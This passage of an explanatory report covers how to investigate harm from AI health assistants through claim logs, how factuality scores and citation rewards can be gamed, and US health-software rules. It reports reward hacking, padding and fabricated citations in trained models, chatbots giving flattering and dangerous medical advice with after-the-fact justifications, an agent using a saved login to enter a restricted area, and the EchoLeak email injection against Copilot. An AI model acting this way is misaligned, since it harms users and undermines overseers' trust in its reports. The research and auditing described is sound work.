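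The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, but they worked out from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

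Their test shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not that the man received it. ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, or described a substitution meant for cleaning, which he then applied to his diet. It may also have warned him. Each possibility would call for a different remedy, and nobody can tell which one happened without the conversation. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosis or treatment.

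A claim log would let an investigator do better. Suppose the user in the invented example takes ibuprofen for three days from 14 March, goes to hospital with a kidney injury, and complains to the company in June.

### Preserve the record

The investigator first has to stop any scheduled deletion. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. On a 30-day schedule, the bromide patient's conversation could have been deleted two months before he reached the hospital. DeVerna and colleagues point out that his doctors then needed several more days to learn that ChatGPT was involved, because he was too confused to tell them.

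Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period, extend it if an incident needs investigation, and store logs longer for uses where harm is more likely or more serious. Advice about drugs surely warrants longer storage, since some injuries take months to appear. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

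The investigator should collect the provider's, the hospital's and the user's copies of the log separately, and check them against any fingerprint that the company stored elsewhere. A conversation identifier from the user helps the provider find the right entries.

### Fix the version and the time

A product name such as GPT-4o covers many versions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone.

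Scott Winters, a pastor who is suing OpenAI over health advice, used GPT-4o from June 2024 until July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) lists updates to the model in January, March and April 2025. An investigator who tested only the last version could blame it for a fault that an earlier one introduced, or miss a fault that OpenAI had already fixed. Investigators should therefore get the exact version from the log entry, and the provider's change records should show how it differed from the previous version.

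### Reconstruct what the user saw

In the invented case, the flag appeared seven seconds after the sentence about three days, and the company sent its correction on the user's third day on the drug. The investigator needs to know what time the correction was sent and needs some evidence of whether it reached the user before they took the last tablet.

The investigator also needs everything the model received, which can include text that isn't in the conversation. According to the Winters complaint, ChatGPT began automatically compiling memories from users' earlier chats in April 2025. Its memories about Winters included his view that people should focus on trusting God more. The complaint connects these memories with later answers that mixed medical advice with religious language. A printout of one conversation wouldn't show which memories the software had given the model.

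### Find the faulty step

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. *System factors* come from development, such as the training data or the developer's standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from a particular use, such as a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in carrying out the task, such as overlooking a document. The term doesn't imply that a model thinks as people do. An incident often has causes in more than one group.

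They tried the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Public information was enough to identify the malicious email and the failure to filter it, but not to determine whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had distinguished the two and complied anyway. They would need Microsoft's logs and system documentation to find out. The framework borrows from aviation and other safety-critical industries, but this example doesn't show that it leads investigators to the right cause.

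Going through the steps that produced the answer is more practical for a claim log, because most of those steps have their own fields in the log. The table does this for the claim that three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone taking lisinopril.

| What the investigator finds | Faulty step | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved document wrongly gives three days as safe | Source | Remove the document and trace other answers that used it |
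| The collection has a warning about the combination, but the search didn't return it | Retrieval | Fix the search, or always include the label's section on interactions |
| No retrieved document gives a safe duration | Writing | Train or instruct the model to tell users that the duration is unknown |
| The sentence never became a claim | Splitting | Extend the extractor to cover advice |
| The checker scored the claim above the threshold | Checker | Retest the checker on drug claims and reconsider the threshold |
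| The flag appeared after the sentence | Display | Hold such sentences until the check is complete |
| The flag appeared with the sentence, and the user took the drug anyway | Perhaps the wording of the flag | Test other wordings on users |

The stored entry points to two faults. The model wrote a duration that none of the documents contained, and the display at first showed it without a warning. The checker worked, since it scored the claim well below the threshold.

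Retrieval is harder to rule out because the log lists only what the search returned. The investigator has to search the collection again to see whether the first search missed anything relevant. If the collection contains no guidance on combining the two drugs, the company should add some.

The entry also doesn't show why the model wrote "three days". The model may have repeated something from training or misread one of the documents. The removal tests described earlier could help distinguish these explanations.

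### Test whether the fault recurs

The investigator should rerun the same version with the full stored context, and do so many times, because the text can differ on each run. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that appears in 18% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in five runs, and it takes 16 runs to bring that chance below 5%. For a fault that appears in 1% of runs, it takes 299 runs. A few clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that the user is mistaken about what the assistant wrote.

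Control runs can show whether a suspected cause matters. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that recreates reported incidents involving AI agents, with and without the cause named in the report. The system reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. Five models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of sessions with the cause and in at most 1% of the controls. In the replication of a Medicare incident, the models used a browser's saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the cause and in none of the 30 controls.

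For the ibuprofen answer, the control could be the same conversation plus a document stating that no safe duration is known. If the claim about three days disappears, the document's absence was part of the cause, and adding it should help other users. If the claim persists, the company will have to change the model or block the sentence.

The stored answer proves that the assistant wrote the sentence. Even if the old version is still available and reproduces the sentence when rerun, that shows only that the assistant could have written it.

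### Look for other affected users

A faulty document is the easiest cause to trace, because every log entry that relied on it contains its fingerprint. The company can use those entries to list the answers and contact the users. If the model invented the claim, there is no shared document to search for, so the company has to search for claims with a similar meaning, such as "A short course of ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril", and have people review the matches. Searching by meaning is easier in a claim log than in a store of whole conversations, because each claim is a short sentence that makes sense alone.

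The company should also count how many users asked the same question and received a safe answer. Ten harmful answers among 20 would suggest a fault in the design, while ten among 100,000 would suggest a rare error that could be difficult to reproduce.

Existing public incident databases are a poor substitute for this search. Ezell and colleagues note that they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, so they usually lack the logs and version details needed to tell whether two incidents came from the same fault.

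### What an ordinary transcript already gives

Lawyers are already building cases from chat records that have no claim-level data. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters, a Florida man, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs) on 13 July 2025. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

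The complaint quotes dated messages at length. In June 2025, after several dizzy spells, Winters was spending most of his time in a recliner, and ChatGPT assured him this was right. According to the complaint, it suggested his condition would become serious only after another 8–10 episodes. Hours before the embolism, he described tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". A graph in the complaint plots his use of ChatGPT against the number of times it advised him to consult a healthcare professional, and the complaint alleges that this advice became rarer as his use grew.

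ChatGPT had attributed Winters's symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. In his medical records, a hospital doctor wrote that he didn't believe Winters had it, and occupational therapists noted his use of ChatGPT. This is still one side's allegations and the messages it selected, but it is far more evidence than the bromide patient's doctors had.

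Other complaints give similar detail. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family of Samuel Nelson, a student, alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom on the day of his overdose. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes an October 2026 report of a suit by David Rosenthal, who alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and instructed him on doses.

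A company's internal flags can matter as much as the messages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. She says the company had deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A stored verdict of "not supported" could likewise be evidence that a company's software had detected a problem before the user was hurt.

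Researchers can find patterns in plain transcripts too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of people who experienced delusions while using chatbots. Its open-source tool uses a language model to label recurring behaviour. The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand. They found frequent claims that the chatbot was sentient and, in a few cases, encouragement of self-harm.

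A complete transcript shows what was said, in what order, and often what the user reported doing next, but not whether ChatGPT had a source for telling Winters to wait for 8–10 more episodes. Claim-level records could show what the search returned, whether any of it supported that number, and whether a checker examined the claim. They would be most useful for deciding what to fix. A court that only needs to know what the assistant told the user can get that from the transcript.

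### What the log can't establish

A log shows what appeared on the screen but not whether the user read it or acted on it. Records of scrolling and clicks help a little, but a user can scroll past a warning without noticing it. Pharmacy receipts, messages to relatives and the user's own account of events are better evidence of whether the user followed the advice.

The log also cannot establish the medical cause. Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he had moved so little. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, he may already have been ill when ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in the recliner, and the main harm could have been the delay in treatment. Even a perfect log could not show what he would have done without the advice, since he was already resting before ChatGPT approved of it and an emergency crew had told him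 that his condition appeared stable.

The claim log also doesn't capture omissions, because a missing warning has no entry. Much of the Winters complaint is about advice that ChatGPT didn't give, such as telling him to go to hospital. His lawyers could show the alleged decline in such advice only by reading the whole transcript.

When an investigator asks the assistant why it gave the advice, its explanation may be wrong. Winters once pointed out that ChatGPT had first discouraged medication and then recommended it. ChatGPT replied that his nervous system had needed to stabilize before it could handle drugs. It gave this justification after the fact, and nothing in the transcript shows that it describes how the earlier answer came about. Reasoning written before an answer isn't certain to be faithful either, but it can contain a false assumption that the investigator can check.

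### Evidence that such records help

No study has yet shown that claim logs make investigations of harm faster or more accurate. The closest evidence comes from *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They used 64 saved actions from simulated banking tasks to test whether a reader can work out which record an AI agent cited. The agents had cited their inputs by short codes such as "in-3", and the readers were two language models.

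In 28 cases, nobody could know which record a code meant without a table linking the two. When the researchers withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of them. It was right 22 times, but these were guesses that an investigator couldn't defend. With the table, it gave 24 correct answers backed by the evidence and made four unsupported assertions. The other reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, made 21 unsupported assertions without the table and five with it.

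Even with the table, each model made mistakes in 15 of the 64 cases. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up codes made none, and it declined to answer when the link was missing. A claim log should therefore keep the link between each citation number and its document, and investigators should use simple software for such lookups. Yun and colleagues didn't test human investigators, and they didn't measure speed or the quality of real casework.

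Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go further and try to calculate who is responsible for a harm. Their system covers groups of AI agents, machines and people that send each other commands. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of actions X whose change would have prevented the harm, while holding a set of other facts W as they were. Each participant in X gets the grade

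ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in the two sets. Audita reruns the events to confirm each cause before reporting it.

If either of two commands alone would have caused the accident, both have to change to prevent it, so each gets a grade of ½. In the ibuprofen case, suppose the harm to be explained is that the user read the sentence without a warning. Either removing the sentence or showing the flag in time would have prevented this, so each fault gets a 1. The grades measure how much each fault mattered and don't have to add up to 1.

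Du and Chen introduced faults into a group of language models that solved mathematics problems together. The total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones was 0.159 for Audita, 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In simulated robot accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An investigator should be wary of giving a log to a chatbot and asking who caused the harm.

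Tests of tampering also showed that forged entries in an unsigned log made an innocent participant look responsible in all 450 trials, but did not change the verdict when the log was signed. Deleting entries from the signed log made the verdict less precise, but the range of grades Audita reported always included the correct one.

These results are less impressive than they look, partly because Du and Chen defined the correct grades with the same theory of causation that Audita uses, which favors it over its rivals. All the accidents were also simulated. On existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 41% of cases, no better than the language-model judges. With a commercial model on a company's servers, reruns give only statistical evidence. Audita also needs an event that happens at a definite time, so it is poorly suited to harm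 that builds up gradually, such as bromide poisoning.

Audita's most useful idea for a health assistant is that failing to take a required action can count as a cause. This is possible because the operator registers each participant's duties in advance. A developer could register a rule that any answer about ibuprofen must mention its interaction with the user's other drugs, and the log would then record a missing warning as a breach. But the outcome depends heavily on who writes the rules. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

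## How the checks can be gamed

An assistant can get a better support score without giving better answers. Suppose an answer has four claims, three of them supported, so its score is 75%. If the assistant adds six trivial supported statements, such as "Ibuprofen is a medicine", the score rises to 90%, but the unsupported claim is still there. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer who selects or trains models for a high score will favour whatever raises it.

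### Padding with easy claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far padding can raise a score. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write obvious statements and another to repeat the same facts in different words. They also built a countermeasure that discards obvious and repeated claims before scoring. The table shows the percentage of claims that were supported.

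| Answers | Biographies, FActScore | Biographies, with CORE | Medical, SAFE | Medical, with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| Obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 | 83.6 | 4.2 |
| Repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 | 87.3 | 1.8 |

The medical scores were already high and padding barely raised them, but nearly useless answers scored as well as normal ones. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies. When they added enough filler, these biographies scored higher than the originals.

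CORE gives each claim c the weight

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "This person exists". If H makes a claim nearly certain, its weight is close to zero. CORE then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another. Jiang and colleagues don't guarantee that it stops other kinds of padding.

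An easier safeguard is to report the number of unsupported claims per answer next to the percentage. In the example above, that number is one before and after the padding.

### Vague and incomplete answers

An answer can pass the checks by being vague. For example, "Some people should be careful with ibuprofen" is easy to support but tells the user almost nothing. Leaving out the most important fact can also help an answer pass, because it removes a claim that might have failed.

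In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary scores change little when an answer's most important fact is missing or wrong. They took model answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove the most important fact from one copy of each answer and falsify it in another. One altered answer made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore stayed about the same when the fact was missing and dropped by only about 5–7% when it was wrong. Answers to questions with a single correct answer contained 22 claims on average, of which about four were vital, so one false claim hardly changed the score.

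One countermeasure has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important. An answer fails if any of its vital claims lacks support, or if it omits a vital fact from a list compiled from source documents. This method detected altered answers more reliably than the ordinary scores did, but it depends on the model labelling the right facts as vital.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a graded version. A language model rates how relevant and how central each reference fact f is, and the two ratings combine into an importance score. The answer's score is

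weighted recall = (total importance of the facts it covers) / (total importance of all the facts)

Suppose the list for the ibuprofen question contains the interaction with lisinopril (importance 1), the usual dose (0.5) and the time the drug takes to work (0.25). An answer that omits the interaction covers two of the three facts, but its weighted recall is 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

Without weighting, GPT-4o-mini covered 7% of the reference facts (recall) on one set of open-ended prompts, while 33% of its claims had support (precision). Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are generally better at precision than at recall. But in another of their three tests, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The models they tested are also old now.

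Quotations can be incomplete in the same way, for example if an answer copies the label's sentence about pain relief but nothing from its section on interactions. A list of required facts would catch this. A checker might also catch it by searching the rest of the document for conditions and warnings about the same drug.

### Training a model on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

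Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models on the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages. That reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences copied from the passages, and s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of sentences the model wrote itself. Copied sentences nearly always pass, so a model can raise R by copying more, even if its own sentences become no more reliable. The table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned, in percent except for length. "Empty" sentences are those that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

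| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Plus a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Plus a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

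Every trained version received a higher reward than the original model but included the correct answer less often. Each penalty suppressed one shortcut but encouraged another.

Pham and colleagues' method gives credit to a sentence only if it is supported, is not copied and adds something beyond the question. It also compares sentences with one another instead of rewarding whole answers. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, it cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. Human annotators checked one model and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. But the method also made models refuse less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, which would be a serious fault in a health assistant.

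A model can also raise its score by adding correct but off-topic facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early model that answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding precision alone raised it from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for more supported facts raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. A reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%.

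In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Chen and colleagues'. They could not reproduce any of the five in full, and on shared tests none was substantially better than the untrained model. Their rerun of Chen and colleagues' method improved precision by 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points on two test sets, whereas the original gains were about 20 points. But the rerun used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't refute the published result.

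The replication confirms that the reward gives credit for irrelevant facts. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it knew nothing about him, described garden designers in general, and scored 0.93 for factuality. The training may not have caused this behavior, because removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 7 points for the untrained model and by 4 for the trained one.

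The clearest case of a misleading score in the replication is KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If a model has a chance p of being right, trying to answer earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below two thirds. The released model's accuracy on 500 hard questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its developers had reported. But that measure leaves out refusals, which rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing refusal rates and claim counts with every score, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

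### Rewarding citations

Citations are easier to count than to check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. Models that had only learned to predict text had a fabrication rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for those further trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Asking for citations raised the rate in the further-trained models but lowered it in the text-prediction models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. One text-prediction model that Naboulsi added later fabricated more when asked for citations, so the drop may not be general.

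Naboulsi then trained a simple evaluator on only surface features of the citations, not on whether the sources existed. It scored the output of the models with further training higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since the models may simply have followed the request for sources. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

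Actual citation rewards do check support, but they leave gaps. The one in *DR Tulu* (2025), which presents a research agent, is

0.6 × (citation F1) + 0.4 × (share of citations that match a retrieved snippet)

An answer could earn 0.4 if all its citations point to real snippets, even if none of those snippets support its claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights, and its judge may rate a claim "fully supported" when only "most information" in it has support, so a claim that names the right drug but the wrong duration might pass. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) adds a reward based on altering the evidence, to discourage citations that the model did not rely on.

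### Weak, circular and planted sources

A checker will pass a false claim if some page contains it, so anyone who wants an assistant to repeat a claim has a reason to publish it where the assistant will search. The stem-cell pages described earlier, from clinics that sell an unrelated therapy, may have been written to attract searches.

Sources can also be circular. If an AI-written page repeats an assistant's mistake, the assistant may later cite that page as support. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among those that four AI search engines cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how publishers get AI search engines to cite them, reports an audit of this kind by Allaham and Diakopoulos, in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. This is not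 the share of circular citations, because detectors make mistakes and an AI-written page can be accurate. The survey also reports that 71–86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and topic.

The log should record the quality of each source separately from whether the source supports the claim. Ten pages that copy one press release should count as one source. For drug advice, a company could accept only labels and guidelines on an approved list, which keeps planted pages out unless someone approves them. But a narrow list would cause many more flags on true claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages had supported.

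### What the company can choose

The company that runs an assistant can improve its figures without changing the model, because it usually decides how to calculate them. For example, it can count safety boilerplate as claims. Alvarez and colleagues exclude boilerplate unless it contains a concrete fact, a sensible rule to copy.

A vendor could also make a checker look better by publishing only its precision on the claims used to choose its threshold. Alvarez and colleagues reported that ProvenanceGuard's precision was 0.74 on the claims they used for this purpose, but 0.67 on the separate test set.

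The rules for scoring unusual answers, such as those without claims, can matter even more. Amatya and colleagues tested one method whose answers were about one word long and mostly contained no claim. Its precision was 10% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78% if they were left out. Changing the evidence from web pages to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers and changed their ranking.

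The company also decides what to log. A stored verdict of "not supported" can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the company has a reason to check fewer claims or keep fewer verdicts. Fingerprints can reveal altered log entries but not skipped checks.

One remedy is to set the rules before anyone sees the results. Naboulsi published the predictions, the analysis methods and a fingerprint of the question set before querying any model. When the main prediction, about where fabrication would rise most, turned out wrong, Naboulsi had to report it. Naboulsi later replaced 45 court opinions that broke the study's own date rule, and kept the original file so others could compare the two. A company could likewise give an outside auditor its threshold, its definition of a claim and its sampling method before a test.

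It should also publish how many answers it sampled, how many sentences the extractor dropped, and how many claims it checked. Outsiders can rarely see this much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

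### Second checkers, human audits and planted errors

A checker kept out of training can reveal whether a model has just learned the first checker's mistakes. Pham and colleagues used two such checkers, which confirmed the improvement in 20 and 19 of the 20 combinations. But a second checker can miss the same problems as the first. Both also passed copied sentences more readily than original ones, so neither would have flagged the 14-word answers. A developer also needs to measure more than support, such as length, refusals and whether readers find the answer useful.

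Human audits can also catch errors in the countermeasures. Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. Of the claims the relevance filter removed, only 55% were irrelevant. The two researchers agreed on whether the claim was supported in 78% of cases, so one auditor is not enough. The auditors, not the company, should draw the sample at random from all conversations, including those without flags.

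An auditor can test a checker by planting errors, because the right verdict is then known. Wanner and colleagues found this way that FActScore hardly changes when a key fact is false. If an auditor plants 100 errors and the checker catches 80, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. The auditor should also plant supported claims to measure false flags. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) suggests also adding phrases that change no facts and checking whether the score changes.

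Auditors should repeat these tests, because a checker can get worse while in use. Naboulsi's judge looked up references online, and partway through the study it began failing to confirm works that exist. Auditors would notice such a change quickly if they included a few references known to be real in each batch. They should plant errors only in test conversations, since a real user might act on one.

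## What health regulators require and what has been proposed

A company can leave anything it wants out of its claim log unless a law or regulator prevents this. Health care has more rules about evidence and records than most fields, but few of them apply to the assistants that most patients use, and the main US rules don't require a source for each claim.

### Which assistants the rules reach

The same answer about ibuprofen can fall under different US rules, depending on who receives it and which software delivers it.

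| Assistant | Main health rules |
|---|---|
| Tool that advises clinicians | Not a medical device if it passes a four-part test; professional licensing, malpractice law and the hospital's own review still apply |
| Tool supplied with certified health-record software | Federal certification rules, and device rules if it is also a device |
| Software that counts as a medical device | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
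| General chatbot | Almost none in practice |

DeVerna and colleagues write that consumer chatbots are subject to no medical oversight, and that the privacy rules for medical records don't cover the mainstream ones. They cite a March 2026 survey in which about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice.

US law is unclear on whether general chatbots are medical devices. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But the definition depends on the software's intended use, and the makers of general chatbots can point to terms like OpenAI's, which say its services are not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software. A hospital that offers patients an assistant for questions about their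 medicines would find it harder to argue that the assistant is not meant to give medical advice.

### The FDA's test of independent review

A law from December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
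2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a health record or a drug label.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include a tool that lets a clinician enter several drug names and see their known interactions. An assistant that warns a pharmacist about combining ibuprofen and lisinopril could therefore avoid device regulation. If it gives the same warning to the patient, it fails the third criterion.

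Claim-level sources bear mainly on the fourth. The FDA recommends several kinds of information for meeting it, and a claim log can supply some of them:

| What the FDA recommends providing | What a claim log can supply |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | Nothing |
| The medical information the software needs, and its required quality | The parts of the health record that it used |
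| How developers built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results | Nothing directly, though people can use the log to measure error rates |
| Facts about this patient, and anything missing or unexpected | The supporting passages, the documents searched and the claims without a source |
| Identified sources that the clinician can consult, such as a guideline with its date or version | The link, the exact passage and the source snapshot |

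Two of the FDA's examples show that access to sources can affect whether software counts as a device. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, shows which ones most closely match the patient, and provides the warnings from the drug labels. This software isn't a device. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression in a similar way, but the clinician can't get the full reports or see which studies match the patient. That software is a device, even though the clinician has time to review the evidence and knows which patient data it used.

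A developer could add a source to every claim and still fail the FDA's test of whether a clinician can independently review the recommendation. The answer might omit a drug's warnings, and the clinician would also need to know how the developer tested the assistant. Claim-level sources aren't strictly necessary either, because the FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review. For example, one guideline might be enough to support a whole recommendation.

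Claims from a model's memory are harder to defend because a clinician can't review the basis for a statement like "Three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone on lisinopril" if no document contains it. In another FDA example, software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings is still a device if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

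The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasons. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem that the software didn't mention. It recommends showing the information that matters most for the decision and keeping further detail available. A claim log can do this by showing flags beside the text and opening the full entry on a click.

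### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

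Urgency used to count under both the third and fourth criteria. It now counts only under the fourth, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the slides from a public briefing in March. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte concludes in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. Clinicians who use those products will depend more on their own ability to check the evidence.

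The guidance isn't binding, although the 2016 law is. Its recommendations on independent review cover what a clinician can see when using the software, but don't include keeping a copy of what was shown. A product could show excellent sources on the screen and pass the test without leaving any record for an investigator six months later.

### The 31 source attributes

The rules for health-record software came closer to requiring written documentation. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. Hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. When the department announced the HTI-1 rule in December 2023, it reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software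 (HHS, 2023).

From January 2025, HTI-1 required certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a program that warns of sepsis, to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Despite the name, most of these describe the tool and not the evidence behind a particular output. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay by a clinician, lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. People often compare these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

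The rule probably covered some AI assistants. According to Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*, large language models would likely count as predictive tools if the developer of the certified software supplied them to support decisions. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the tool could come from another company, as long as that developer explicitly offered it to customers.

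From a model card for the assistant in the invented example, a hospital could have learned which patients the developer had tested it on and how often it was wrong. But the card would have been the same for every answer, so nobody could have used it to find out that the claim about three days had no source, or that the lisinopril warning came from the drug label and not the health record.

Two other parts of HTI-1 came a little closer to a claim log. For decision support based on published evidence, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists a bibliographic citation of the research or guideline behind the tool. This identifies a source, but again only one per tool. Certified software also had to let some users export feedback on a tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the export's fields as the intervention, action taken, user, date, location and user's comments.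 Such an export could show that a doctor had overridden a warning on a certain day, but it had no field for the passage behind the warning.

### How HTI-5 removed them

In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final version, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. One of the revisions ends the model-card requirement on 28 December 2026, less than two years after it began.

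Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule deletes the source attributes, the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and the duty to keep both up to date. The deleted paragraphs include the one that contained the bibliographic citation requirement, so it seems to be going too.

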